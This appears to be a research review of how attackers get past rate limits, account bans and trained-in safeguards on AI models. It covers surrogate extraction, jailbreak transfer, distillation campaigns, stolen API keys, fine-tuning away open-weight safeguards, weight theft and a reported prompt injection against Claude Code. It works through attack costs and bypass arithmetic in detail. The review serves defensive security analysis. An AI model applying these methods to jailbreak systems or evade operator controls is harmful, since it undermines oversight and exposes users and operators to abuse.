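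A limit of 100 queries per account per day would stretch the 800-query attack to eight days and the 64,000-query one to 640 days, so a strict quota offers real protection for a complicated model. Papernot and colleagues note that attackers could get around it by splitting the queries among several cooperating users. They also found that adding a fixed number of new images in later rounds, instead of doubling the set, reduced the queries needed from 6,400 to 2,000 with little or no loss of success.

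### Extraction with harmless questions

For language models, Angell and colleagues showed in 2025 that an attacker can build a useful surrogate without asking the target anything forbidden. They sent the target 52,000 harmless prompts from a public collection and trained another model to imitate its answers. They did this with three pairs of open-weight models, each from different developers, with the target standing in for a closed service.

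They also trained the surrogate on 5,120 of its own refusals. Further training can weaken a model's tendency to refuse, and a surrogate that answers everything would be useless for finding prompts that overcome a refusal.

Jailbreaks computed on the trained surrogate worked better on the target than jailbreaks computed on the same model before training. This was true for all three pairs, however strictly the researchers selected the strongest prompts. The surrogate had become more similar to the target internally, mostly early in training. An attacker could therefore probably use fewer than 52,000 queries, though the experiment didn't test how many fewer.

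This is a problem for an operator who relies on flagged queries, because none of the extraction questions is forbidden. With a limit of seven flags per account, the attacker loses no accounts during extraction. A cap of 60 queries a minute delays the work by about 14 hours. Only a limit on total volume would hinder the attacker, and 52,000 ordinary questions is a modest number for a business customer. However, the targets in this experiment had no separate safety classifiers, and a surrogate trained on harmless answers would reveal little about what such a classifier blocks.

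### Why attacks carry over

Separately trained models share some mistakes because their boundaries between answers partly overlap. The usual explanation for the overlap is that the models were trained on similar data with similar objectives, so they respond to similar features.

Gupta and colleagues make this more precise with a simple model. Suppose a network first turns an input x into a list of H numbers, φ(x), its internal representation, and then computes its output as a weighted sum:

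f(x) = w · φ(x)

A second network gives the same output for every input but stores its representation in a rotated form. If an attacker changes the input, both networks go wrong in the same way, because they give the same outputs. If the attacker instead adds a change directly to the first network's internal numbers, the same change points in an unrelated direction inside the second. For a random rotation, it is as likely to help the second network as to harm it, and the average size of the effect, relative to that in the first network, is about

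√(2 / (πH))

With 4,096 internal numbers, that is 1.2%. So attacks on the input should transfer between similar models, but attacks on the internal representation should transfer only if the models' representations happen to align.

Real networks fit this fairly well. Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. Changes to the images worked about as well on the other classifiers as on the ones they were made for, or slightly less well. Changes to the internal layers mostly did not work on the other classifiers.

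The same idea may explain a result about vision-language models. These models accept pictures as well as text, usually by using an adapter to convert the picture into a language model's internal representation. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested more than 40 such models and found it very hard to make a picture that jailbroke models other than those it was designed for. Attacks carried over only partly even between models with the same starting weights, and failed when one had gone through a different sequence of training stages.

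Gupta and colleagues argue that each adapter converts pictures in its own way, so a picture acts on the language model more like an internal change than an input. Their test with text supports this. They computed adversarial text strings on two vision-language models at a time and tried them on 14 others. Success ranged from 0% to 100% and tended to be higher when the underlying language models were from the same family. They did not test models that process pictures and text together from the start, so image attacks may behave differently on those models.

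Angell and colleagues looked for a way to predict whether jailbreaks would transfer from one model to another. They first compared how 20 open-weight models represent 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they listed the 100 others that each model represents most similarly, and measured how much two models' lists overlapped. Then they ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on all the models. The more the lists overlapped, the better a prompt's average score on one model predicted whether it would work on the other. No pair of very similar models showed weak transfer, though some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. An attacker can't calculate this overlap for a closed model because it requires the model's internal representations, so they have to guess from what is publicly known about how the model was made.

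Transfer also depends on the kind of prompt. In a later version of the paper, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell et al., 2026), prompts that ask the model to play a character transferred between models far more often than prompts that hide the request in a cipher. A cipher works only if the model can read it and the model's safety training doesn't cover it, which varies between models.

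### From open language models to closed ones

Operators most need to know how well attacks carry over to a commercial model, and the published rates vary greatly. The first three rows of the table come from Zou and colleagues, who computed GCG strings on small open models in 2023 and tried them on the leading commercial chatbots of the time. The next four come from *PsychJail* (2026), which trained an attacker to persuade a model over several messages, then replayed the successful conversations unchanged on three other small open models. The last row comes from *Risk Under Pressure*, which used the newer Qwen3-8B as a stand-in for a closed model.

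| Attack prepared on | Target | Success on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Small open models, chiefly Vicuna | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | up to 84% |
| Small open models, chiefly Vicuna | PaLM-2 | 66% |
| Small open models, chiefly Vicuna | Claude | 2.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Three other small models | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Three other small models | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Three other small models | 55% |
| Mistral-7B | Three other small models | 41% |
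| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen3-8B | 15% |

Preparing these attacks required no queries to the target. Zou and colleagues suggest that one reason for the high success against OpenAI's models in 2023 was that Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers. If they are right, Vicuna was in effect an extracted surrogate, already built and published by somebody else, and the 2.1% success rate against Claude is a better guide to how well attacks work when prepared on a model unrelated to the target. *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models* likewise found that strings made on Vicuna lost much of their effect on other open models.

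The *PsychJail* rates are harder to interpret. The targets were weakly protected, and between 63% and 71% of the original attacks had succeeded with the first message, so a replayed conversation may have worked mainly because these models are easy to persuade. Even so, no practical rate limit would affect the attack, because it usually takes only one or two messages.

The 15% in the last row probably underestimates what a serious attacker could do. Ehghaghi and colleagues used a single tiny surrogate and at most ten steps, while Zou and colleagues computed one string against several models and many requests together. One passage of *Risk Under Pressure* names a larger surrogate, but its results and discussion refer to the tiny one. The success rate on Qwen3-8B rose over the first few steps and then levelled off, so more computing on the same surrogate would probably not have helped much,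 though a better surrogate might.

Gleave's impression in 2026, according to the Cognitive Revolution notes, is that gibberish strings still work as attacks, but those computed on open models now transfer less well to closed ones. The reason given is that companies train their closed models in increasingly different ways. Gleave's organisation regularly tests these models, but no published rates back up this impression. It fits the evidence on similarity and implies that transfer could recover if a company trained an open model on a closed model's answers.

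An attacker can also skip the surrogate and use jailbreaks that other people have published. FAR.AI tested about 1,500 combinations of mostly public techniques, such as claims of authority, role play and simple ciphers, on four commercial models without adapting them to the models' answers. A jailbreak counted as universal if it got detailed, relevant answers to at least 75% of the questions in one area of harm. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and hundreds for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at less than $300 in fees per jailbreak. An attacker who wants to break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol probably has to search for a jailbreak on the live service, where limits and bans can have some effect.

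### A head start on the live search

A surrogate can be useful even if attacks made on it don't work on the target at first. The attacker can start from a nearly successful input and finish the search with live queries to the target.

When the input is an image, a surrogate can save the attacker many queries. With random patterns, 100 queries give a match of only about 0.018 with the true gradient, and the match grows with the square root of the number of queries. Papernot and colleagues observed that a surrogate's gradients are correlated with the target's. If the match between them were 0.1, the attacker would need about 3,000 queries to do as well with random patterns. At 60 queries a minute, the surrogate would save 50 minutes at every step of the search. The attacker can use a query or two to check that each step helped, and go back to random patterns if the surrogate is misleading.

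Gleave says the strongest approach against language models combines persuasive framing, which gets most of the way past the safeguards, with an automated search that then makes the result reliable. Nobody has published how many queries this saves. If it cut the 660,000 queries in Davies and colleagues' attack on Anthropic's classifiers to 66,000, ten accounts could finish in less than two hours instead of 18. If 1% of queries were flagged and each account lasted until its seventh flag, the attacker would use up 94 accounts instead of 943.

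### Training the target on transferred attacks

An operator who can't prevent attackers from preparing attacks offline can try to make those attacks fail, most directly by training the target on adversarial examples. Papernot and colleagues tested this defence on handwritten digits, comparing attacks computed on the target's own weights with attacks computed on a surrogate.

| Largest change in training | Largest change in the attack | Success using the target's weights | Success using a surrogate |
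|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

In the first two rows, attacks computed on the surrogate worked better than attacks computed on the real weights. Training on small changes had flattened the target's response close to each image, so its gradient no longer pointed towards the nearest mistake. The mistakes were still there a little further out, and the surrogate's gradient pointed to them. An operator who measured the defence only with the target's own gradient would have greatly overestimated it. Training on larger changes blocked transferred attacks of the same size. However, the attack used here takes a single step along the gradient, and an attacker with the weights could take many.

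KataGo's developers tried something similar from December 2022, starting 0.08% of the program's training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original attack eventually won none of 50 games against a retrained version that examined only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacking program further against the new KataGo, using about half as much computing as the first time. It won 47% of 400 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, and 17.5% of 40 games when KataGo examined 100,000.

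The retraining made the attack require more computation, and Wang and colleagues think that much more retraining might make it impractical. But they could renew the attack only because the improved KataGo was also free to download. If the developers had kept that version private, they would have had to practise against it on someone else's server.

### Keeping the filter private

Angell and colleagues conclude from their experiments that safeguards trained into the weights will always be vulnerable to attacks developed on a similar model, and they recommend separate safety classifiers instead. If the company keeps the classifier private, the attacker's copy doesn't include it, so the attacker has to learn about it through live queries, which a rate limit can restrict.

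In the earlier example, a prompt works 90% of the time on the copy, and the filter stops 95% of such prompts. If an attacker prepares seven different prompts like this that succeed or fail independently, and the operator flags every failure and closes the account at the seventh flag, the chance of at least one success per account is about 28%. Without the filter, the first prompt would work 90% of the time.

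Secrecy also gives only limited protection. Researchers have got past a chain of safety filters 33% of the time with an attack they prepared without access to it. Classifiers built for the same purpose are likely to share mistakes, as other models do. If a company uses a freely available classifier, the attacker can get a copy of that too.

### Changing the model

Replacing the model with a slightly different one probably won't stop attacks prepared on the old one. Gupta and colleagues' ten image classifiers differed only in their random starting point and shared most of their weaknesses, so retraining the same model from scratch gains little. *One Leak Away* shows that further training from the same base leaves a model open to many of the same jailbreaks.

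Larger changes to the model sometimes stop a prepared attack. An attack that Wang and colleagues trained on the latest version of KataGo also beat a version from about a quarter of the way through its training, but not an even earlier one. Attacks made for the earliest version failed against the later ones. These versions differed greatly in strength, though, and few operators would go back to a much weaker model for security.

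A new release may not be harder to jailbreak than the last one, even at first. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* reports that a public jailbreak for DeepSeek's previous model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The new model refused every forbidden request the testers made directly, but attackers with little skill got past its safeguards at least 98% of the time in every area tested. An operator can test a new model before release by running known jailbreaks for the old model on it, which takes no more effort than an attacker would need.

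## What operators have observed: many accounts, stolen keys and ordinary attackers

In most of the calculations so far, the attacker had between one and a few hundred accounts, at an assumed $2 each. Real customers have held far more. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three Chinese AI companies that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's language model. Each exchange is a prompt and its answer, so it counts as one query.

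The companies wanted the answers as training material. Developers call this distillation, and many legitimately distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Doing this without the owner's permission is model extraction on a very large scale.

### Sixteen million exchanges

| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Step-by-step reasoning, grading of answers, versions of politically sensitive questions that avoid censored topics | Shared payment methods, synchronised traffic, metadata that led to individual researchers |
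| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Use of software tools, coding, computer vision | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and use of software tools | Metadata, infrastructure, timing that matched its product plans |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so none of the three companies was officially allowed any queries. They used proxy services, which open accounts in bulk and resell the access. When Anthropic bans an account, the service replaces it. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' prompts with requests from unrelated customers.

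The 16 million exchanges were spread over 24,000 accounts, an average of about 670 each. At the 20 requests a minute in OpenAI's published example, an account could send 670 in just over half an hour. X's limit of 2,400 posts a day is more than three times that number. At 60 queries a minute, a single account would have needed about six months to send all 16 million, while 24,000 accounts could in principle have finished in 11 minutes. A per-minute cap low enough to hinder this would have made the service useless to everyone else.

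The average varied widely between campaigns, though. Anthropic says Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts. If that means fewer than 1,000, its accounts averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each, while those behind the other two campaigns averaged fewer than 600. A long-term quota might therefore have hindered Moonshot more than the others. But even a lifetime quota of 100 exchanges per account, which few honest customers would accept, would have raised the number of accounts needed for all three campaigns to only 160,000. At $2 each, they would cost $320,000, which a company training a leading model can afford.

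Anthropic found the campaigns by looking at many accounts together. Its example of a typical prompt asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. Plenty of honest customers write prompts like that, but it was suspicious that variations of this one arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Looking for similar prompts resembles stateful detection, but Anthropic also compared payment details, network addresses and timing, which an attacker can't disguise by rewording a prompt.

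It is less clear how quickly this worked. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, but doesn't say how many of the 13 million exchanges had taken place by then. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

The attribution rests on Anthropic's own records, which outsiders can't check, and Anthropic used the announcement to argue for tighter export controls on chips. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that sceptics pointed to Anthropic's own disputes over training data, and includes no reply from the three companies. The Chinese Embassy in Washington responded when the White House made similar accusations in April. PC Gamer quotes the embassy as calling them "pure slander", and TechRadar quotes it as saying that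 Beijing takes intellectual property seriously. Neither response addresses the account numbers.

### The September advisory

In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI supported Anthropic's accusation and extended it to Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say the six companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. This is consistent with Anthropic's earlier statement, reported by Fox News, that it had no evidence of the government directly coordinating the campaigns.

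The advisory explains better than Anthropic's post why one operator's limits have so little effect. The companies send requests through the model developers' own services, through cloud providers that offer the same models, and through resellers whose software automatically hides who the user is. If an operator blocks one route, their software switches to another. So n in the formula for attack time has to include accounts on every platform that offers the model, which no single operator can count. Some companies also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers, which makes heavy use cheap.

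The agencies ask AI companies to take three immediate actions: detect suspicious prompts, accounts and networks, share what they find with one another, and alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. The three actions do not include lower rate limits or identity checks.

The agencies' advice on detection gives limits a different use, which is to help flag suspicious accounts. They suggest watching for new accounts that go straight to their maximum usage, and for subscriptions that carry as much traffic as a large business. An attacker can respond by staying at half the cap and opening twice as many accounts. Some honest customers will also be flagged, such as a company that moves its whole product to a new provider over a weekend.

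Altering answers has the same weakness as returning random labels to someone attacking an image classifier. The agencies report that the distillers already check the quality of the answers they receive to detect such countermeasures. An honest customer under suspicion, however, may unknowingly trust a worse answer.

### How far this applies to jailbreaks

All these campaigns aimed to train rival models. Anthropic does not report anyone using the results to prepare attacks on Claude, and the agencies describe the purpose as cheaper and faster development of competing products. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the White House accused the companies of jailbreaking models to extract more from them, so the alleged jailbreaks served the extraction rather than resulting from it. The agencies add that MiniMax used prompt injections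 to try to convince Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that it was a MiniMax product.

The campaigns are good evidence that a determined organisation can get around per-account limits. They are weaker evidence about someone searching for a jailbreak, because most of the distillers' questions looked harmless and Anthropic had little reason to flag them individually. The campaigns' 16 million exchanges would be enough to run the 660,000-query search by Davies and colleagues 24 times. Flags could still make that search hard. On the earlier assumptions about bans, it would use up between 943 and about 47,000 accounts, depending on how many queries were flagged. The higher number is nearly twice as many accounts as all three companies used together.

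The distilled models could still help attackers later. Anthropic warns that they are unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards. A company that publishes the weights of such a model also gives everyone a possible surrogate for Claude, as Vicuna may have been for ChatGPT in 2023.

### Stolen keys

A proxy service that opens its own accounts has to pay for its queries, but a thief can charge them to someone else's account. Programs usually access a hosted model with an API key, a long secret string that identifies the account to charge. Anyone who has the key can spend the owner's money and use up the owner's rate limit.

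Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes a series of such thefts that Mandiant, Google's incident response business, investigated during the year. Thieves found keys in publicly posted code, broke into badly configured cloud accounts, or tricked employees into handing over an active login. According to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026), fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a day in some cases and reached $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut off access.

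The speeds matter more for rate limits. Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, reports a case from the investigation with more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours. That is over 1,000 a minute, or 17 times the cap of 60 used in most of the examples so far. At that pace, the 660,000 queries in Davies and colleagues' search would take less than 11 hours. Operators give large customers the high limits they need, so a key stolen from a large company is likely to have a high limit.

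Some victims had never used the AI service. Thieves switched it on with stolen cloud credentials, so the victims had no normal traffic to compare with the thieves' traffic. One thief created and deleted short-lived accounts inside the victim's cloud system while watching the billing page to see how much the victim was being charged. David (2026), in *LLMjacking*, adds that another group tested stolen keys by requesting a single token of output each time, and that the victims' detection tools missed these tests.

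*LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a division of labour between the criminals who break in and the operators of "LLM Mixers", which pool stolen keys and sell their use to subscribers. One of these services offered unlimited access to advanced models for about $60 a month and left one victim with almost $1 million in costs. The trade was already well organised a year earlier. Techzine reports that security researchers' decoy servers recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, or 972 a day, from an operation that found exposed AI systems and sold access to them.

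A mixer makes it easier to search for a jailbreak. The subscriber doesn't have to open accounts or pass identity checks, and the queries may be spread over many keys, each belonging to a real company with an ordinary history. If the operator closes an account because of flagged queries, the company whose key was stolen suffers first. An operator may also hesitate longer before banning a large customer than a new, unknown one. But a reseller loses stock whenever a key stops working, so it has a reason to drop subscribers who attract flags. In Google's cases, thieves used the models for their own operations or resold access, and the published accounts don't describe anyone using stolen keys to search for adversarial inputs.

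Google and Mandiant recommend that customers set spending caps and a quota for each model, and restrict what each key can do. These measures should work well to prevent large bills, since customers know their normal usage better than the operator does. A cap of $500 a day would have saved some victims more than $99,500. It would do much less to protect the model, because at the price Davies and colleagues paid, $330 for 660,000 queries, an attacker could still make a million queries a day.

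### Deciding who gets an account

Operators have therefore put more effort into finding out who their customers are. After the distillation campaigns, Anthropic strengthened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the most common routes for opening fraudulent accounts. It also built tools to find coordinated activity across many accounts, and began sharing technical details with other AI companies and cloud providers.

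A stricter identity check makes each account more expensive to replace. Suppose the need for a forged or borrowed identity raises the price of an account from $2 to $50. Both prices are assumptions, used to illustrate which attackers the increase would matter to.

| Attack | Accounts used | Cost at $2 | Cost at $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RayS on one image, with a ban at the seventh flag | 35 | $70 | $1,750 |
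| 660,000-query jailbreak search, 1% flagged, same ban | 943 | $1,886 | $47,150 |
| The three campaigns in Anthropic's report | 24,000 | $48,000 | $1.2 million |

Identity checks are likely to stop hobbyists long before they stop companies. Someone who wants to get one picture past a filter would probably give up at $1,750, but a company that would save months of development might well pay $1.2 million. The checks don't help against a stolen key, because the account belongs to a customer who has already passed them.

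Besides making accounts more expensive, linking them can let an operator close a whole group at once, so that the attacker gains little from having had so many. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, shared payment methods. Payment checks can also prevent such groups from forming, for example by allowing only a few accounts per card. But accounts that appear linked may belong to unrelated users. Hundreds of students can share one university's network address, and a contractor may pay for several clients with the same card.

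The strictest option is to offer a model only to selected customers. An operator with a few hundred customers can investigate each unusual pattern by hand, which is impossible with millions. But this also excludes almost everyone who could have used the model honestly.

### Campaigns nobody noticed

Anthropic and Google could only count the abuse they found, and they found it partly because it was so large. A more careful group could avoid the shared payment methods, synchronised traffic and traceable metadata described in Anthropic's report. Nobody outside the operators, and perhaps nobody inside them, knows what share of campaigns they detect. Three detected campaigns could mean four in total if operators catch three-quarters of them, or 30 if they catch a tenth.

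Small campaigns are the most likely to go undetected. Angell and colleagues improved a surrogate with 52,000 harmless questions, about 0.3% of the traffic in Anthropic's report. If 520 accounts each asked 100 of those questions over a few months, the traffic would look like light use by ordinary customers. Mandiant's cases are also biased towards large losses, because a company calls for help when it loses $100,000 in a day but may not question an extra $330 on a large cloud bill.

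### The case for ordinary security

In *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue that most organisations needn't worry much about adversarial attacks, because attacks on most applications are rare and ordinary controls around the model usually handle them better than training the model to resist them. Such training can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing, and the resulting model usually makes more mistakes on normal inputs.

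They compare the costs with a simple model. Let A be the accuracy of the normal model, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of all inputs that are attacks. If a mistake costs the same whether or not an attacker caused it, and training costs nothing, robustness pays only when

p × A > z

If a model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, robust training is worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs by no more than 0.95 percentage points. Real losses can be much larger. When Chen and colleagues trained their image classifier on adversarial examples, its accuracy fell from 92.2% to 85.4%. On the same assumptions, attacks would have to make up more than 7% of queries to justify that loss. This calculation favours robust training, because it assumes that a robust classifier is as accurate on attacks as on ordinary inputs.

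The result depends heavily on what an attack costs. If a successful attack does k times as much damage as an ordinary mistake, the condition becomes

k × p × (A − z) > (1 − p) × z

With k at 1,000, Chen and colleagues' training would be worthwhile if at least about one query in 12,600 were an attack. Raff and colleagues accept this, and give the example of a bank that lends money by mistake. An honest borrower may return the money, and a court can compel a reluctant one to, but a fraudster may already have moved it abroad. They also make an exception for systems such as fraud detectors, whose users include people trying to cheat them. A model that sorts a company's internal documents has few such users, but the distillation campaigns and the trade in stolen keys show that commercial language models do have them.

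Counting attacks is also misleading when attackers search for a working input on their own copy of the model and send the operator only the result. The value of p in the operator's records may then fall by a factor of thousands, though the damage is the same.

In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) criticise the usual way of testing a defence, which assumes an attacker who knows how it works and can query the model without restriction. They point out that a real model is a small part of a larger system, with passwords, logs and staff who watch for odd behaviour, and that an attacker's probing looks very different from normal use. They found that simple detection could stop existing attacks before they properly started, though they acknowledge it won't suit every application.

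One of their examples is a published attack on software that detects hospital staff opening patient records without good reason. The attack assumes a doctor or nurse who has full access to the detection model and knows at least 30% of the week's record accesses, or about 24,700. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know of about 140. Asking for access to the model would look suspicious, and technical staff who already had it could bypass the detector.

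This is a fair criticism of many laboratory attacks, and it supports modest measures such as rate limits, which don't have to be perfect if there are other defences too. It is less convincing about attackers who adapt. Feng and colleagues' attacks on Blacklight needed only the refusals that the service sent to every user, and they succeeded for a few dollars.

The argument also depends on attackers having to probe the model where someone can see them. Eykholt and colleagues write that an attacker has to interact with the target model even when using a local copy, and they treat obtaining that copy as a sign of a larger security failure. That is reasonable for a hospital's private detector, but anyone can download an open-weight model without breaking into anything, and its developer can't tell an attacker's download from anyone else's.

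## Cases in which a copy got out: released, leaked, taken from devices, or rebuilt from answers

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download a copy. Someone who wants harmful answers can remove the copy's safeguards and use it without attacking any service. An attacker who wants to fool a product built on the model can use the copy to prepare an input, but still has to get that input past the product.

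### Removing the safeguards from released weights

A company that runs its own model can filter prompts, log them and ban users. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that none of this applies once the weights are public. Only the safeguards trained into the weights remain, mainly a tendency to refuse, and most of them are easy to remove. A few steps of fine-tuning (further training on new examples) can be enough, as can deleting certain neurons.

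Researchers have tried to make safeguards that survive fine-tuning. RepNoise, from 2024, scrambles the model's internal representation of harmful questions and answers. Its developers reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on as many as 10,000 harmful examples. Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR), also from 2024, first makes a model forget dangerous knowledge, such as knowledge about biological weapons, and then trains it so that fine-tuning doesn't restore it. Its developers tested it against 28 attacks and claimed that it resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning.

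Qi and colleagues repeated some of the original tests with almost the same setup. For RepNoise, they changed only one thing, shuffling the training examples, and ran each attack five times. At two of the settings, the worst of the five runs left the model about as harmful as one without RepNoise. Rerunning the attacks with different random choices also broke TAR.

An attacker who has the weights can repeat the fine-tuning as often as they like and keep the best result. If each run has a one in five chance of succeeding, ten runs give an 89% chance of at least one success. Nobody can limit the number of runs, so the safeguard has to withstand every run the attacker makes.

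Qi and colleagues suggest that developers make narrower promises, as the makers of safes do. One standard rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. That is useful to a shopkeeper whose alarm brings the police within ten minutes, but someone who has downloaded a model can attack it for as long as they want. Qi and colleagues accept that such methods may still make attacks harder for some attackers.

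In February 2025, FAR.AI described the safeguards of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, as "illusory and easily removed" on its *News* page. That July, it released a toolkit to measure the gap between what a model refuses to do and what it could do without its safeguards. FAR.AI's later tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed that attackers may not need to change the weights, because prompts alone can be enough to bypass the safeguards.

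Closed models can have a similar problem if the operator lets customers fine-tune them. FAR.AI found in 2023 that 15 harmful examples, or 100 harmless ones, could remove core safeguards from GPT-4 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. A rate limit wouldn't help, because 15 examples fit into a single upload. The operator can at least inspect the upload and test the resulting model.

### Attacking a product through its public base model

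For the second kind of attacker, MITRE describes an exercise by a Microsoft red team, a group that attacks its own company's systems to find weaknesses. The target was a new product for running AI on customers' devices. The team worked out which public model the product was based on, obtained it, and studied its answers. They then built a program that kept making changes to an image, too small for people to notice, until the model got it wrong. The product also got the altered image wrong.

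MITRE doesn't say how many images the team sent to the product or how long the exercise took. The team searched on the public version, so it may have sent the product only the finished image.

### LLaMA

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion weights, and offered the weights to researchers who applied. About a week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the weights through a file-sharing network. The files totalled about 220 gigabytes, which takes about five hours to download on a home connection of 100 megabits a second. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but it couldn't recall the ones people already had.

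Meta offered no public LLaMA service at the time, so it had no queries to limit. Other companies were more exposed. Zou and colleagues prepared their 2023 attacks on commercial chatbots using Vicuna, a further-trained version of LLaMA. But the leak may have made little difference to those attacks, because Vicuna's developers were academics who could have applied for the weights. Within five months, Meta published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use.

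### A stolen model used against its own service

MITRE's record of another red team exercise, against Microsoft's cloud service Azure, covers the whole sequence from theft to finished attack.

1. The team gathered information about the target model and used a valid account to enter the company's network.
2. They found the model file and its training data, and copied both.
3. They computed adversarial examples offline, using the stolen weights.
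4. They submitted the examples to the live service to check that they worked.
5. They sent the working examples again to carry out the attack.

Only the last two steps involved queries to the live model. MITRE does not give the number of queries or the duration. A very strict rate limit might have delayed the checking, but better control over who could read the model file would have prevented the attack.

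MITRE also describes a weakness in Ray, software that spreads AI work across many computers. Some organisations had left its control panel open to the internet, and its interface for submitting jobs didn't check who was using it. Researchers saw work from several organisations running on exposed systems, along with cryptocurrency miners and signs that intruders had controlled the machines remotely. They concluded that attackers could have taken production models, but it is unknown whether anyone copied one.

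### Fireworks AI

Fireworks AI runs models for more than 10,000 business customers, including the coding company Cursor and the software company Notion. On 6 October 2026, it discovered that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. In its first notice, Fireworks said it had found no sign of access to customers' models or datasets (林, 2026, *警惕AI資安風險*). But on 9 November, it said the intruders had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts (Claims Journal, 2026, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*).

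In a second intrusion, according to Greig (2026) in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, criminals attacked an outside cloud provider on 23 October and used it the next day to reach Fireworks' development machines, where they ran their own program. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) reports that Fireworks detected this the same day and has seen no successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems since 25 October.

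The reports disagree about which intrusion exposed the models. Claims Journal links the models to the first intrusion, in early October, while 杨 links the wider loss of customer data to the second. If the models were taken in the first, up to 34 days passed between the discovery of the breach and the public notice about the models, while professional investigators were at work. In that time, a thief could have prepared attacks on a customer's product before the customer knew of the risk.

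It is also unclear what "incomplete" means here. A snapshot saved partway through training can run like any other model, and Gupta and colleagues found that attacks made on one such snapshot often worked on others. A file with parts missing may not run at all.

None of the reports mentions anyone using the weights offline or attacking a live system with them. Fireworks linked the intrusions to the trade in stolen model access, so the thieves may have cared more about the secrets, which can include keys, than about the weights. Fireworks replaced credentials, isolated the affected systems and restricted network routes. 杨 adds that, for some services, it temporarily stopped customers from uploading and downloading datasets themselves. These steps protect stored data and accounts but have no effect on copies already taken.

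### Limiting how fast weights can leave

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024), a RAND report, lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, including bribing employees and breaking into the machines that run it. It proposes five levels of security. The lowest should stop amateurs, the third should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and the fifth should stop the most capable states even when the theft is a top priority for them. According to the report, companies cannot reach the fifth level without help from governments.

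In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic announced more than 100 security measures for its weights. They are meant to stop most attackers, but not the most capable state programmes or some sophisticated insiders. One measure, a kind of rate limit, restricts how much data can leave the computers where the weights are stored.

This works because the weights are large. A model with 500 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up a terabyte. If a thief can copy out only ten gigabytes a day unnoticed, stealing the model takes 100 days, during which the operator can look for the thief. Compressing each weight to four bits would cut that to 25 days. The 7-billion-weight version of LLaMA, at about 14 gigabytes, would take less than two days.

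An operator can limit outgoing data without inconveniencing customers, who receive answers and never weights. The limit has to exempt answers, because a popular service sends far more than ten gigabytes of them (about 2.5 million answers of 4,000 characters each). The operator also has to make sure that a thief can't disguise weights as answers.

### NeuralHash and other models on phones

A company that puts a model on customers' devices can't keep the file from those customers. In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would check photographs for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to iCloud, its online storage service. A neural network called NeuralHash would reduce each picture to a 96-bit fingerprint, designed to stay the same if someone resized or compressed the picture. The system would compare that fingerprint with the fingerprints of known images.

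Apple designed the comparison so that the phone would never receive the result. An attacker would have got no answers from the live system, however many pictures they uploaded, which is stricter than any rate limit.

But the network had to run on the phone. Within two weeks of the announcement, a programmer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar found a version of the network in software that Apple had already shipped, and published instructions for extracting it. Within about a day, the researcher Cory Cornelius used the copy to produce a collision, a patch of grey noise with the same fingerprint as a photograph of a dog.

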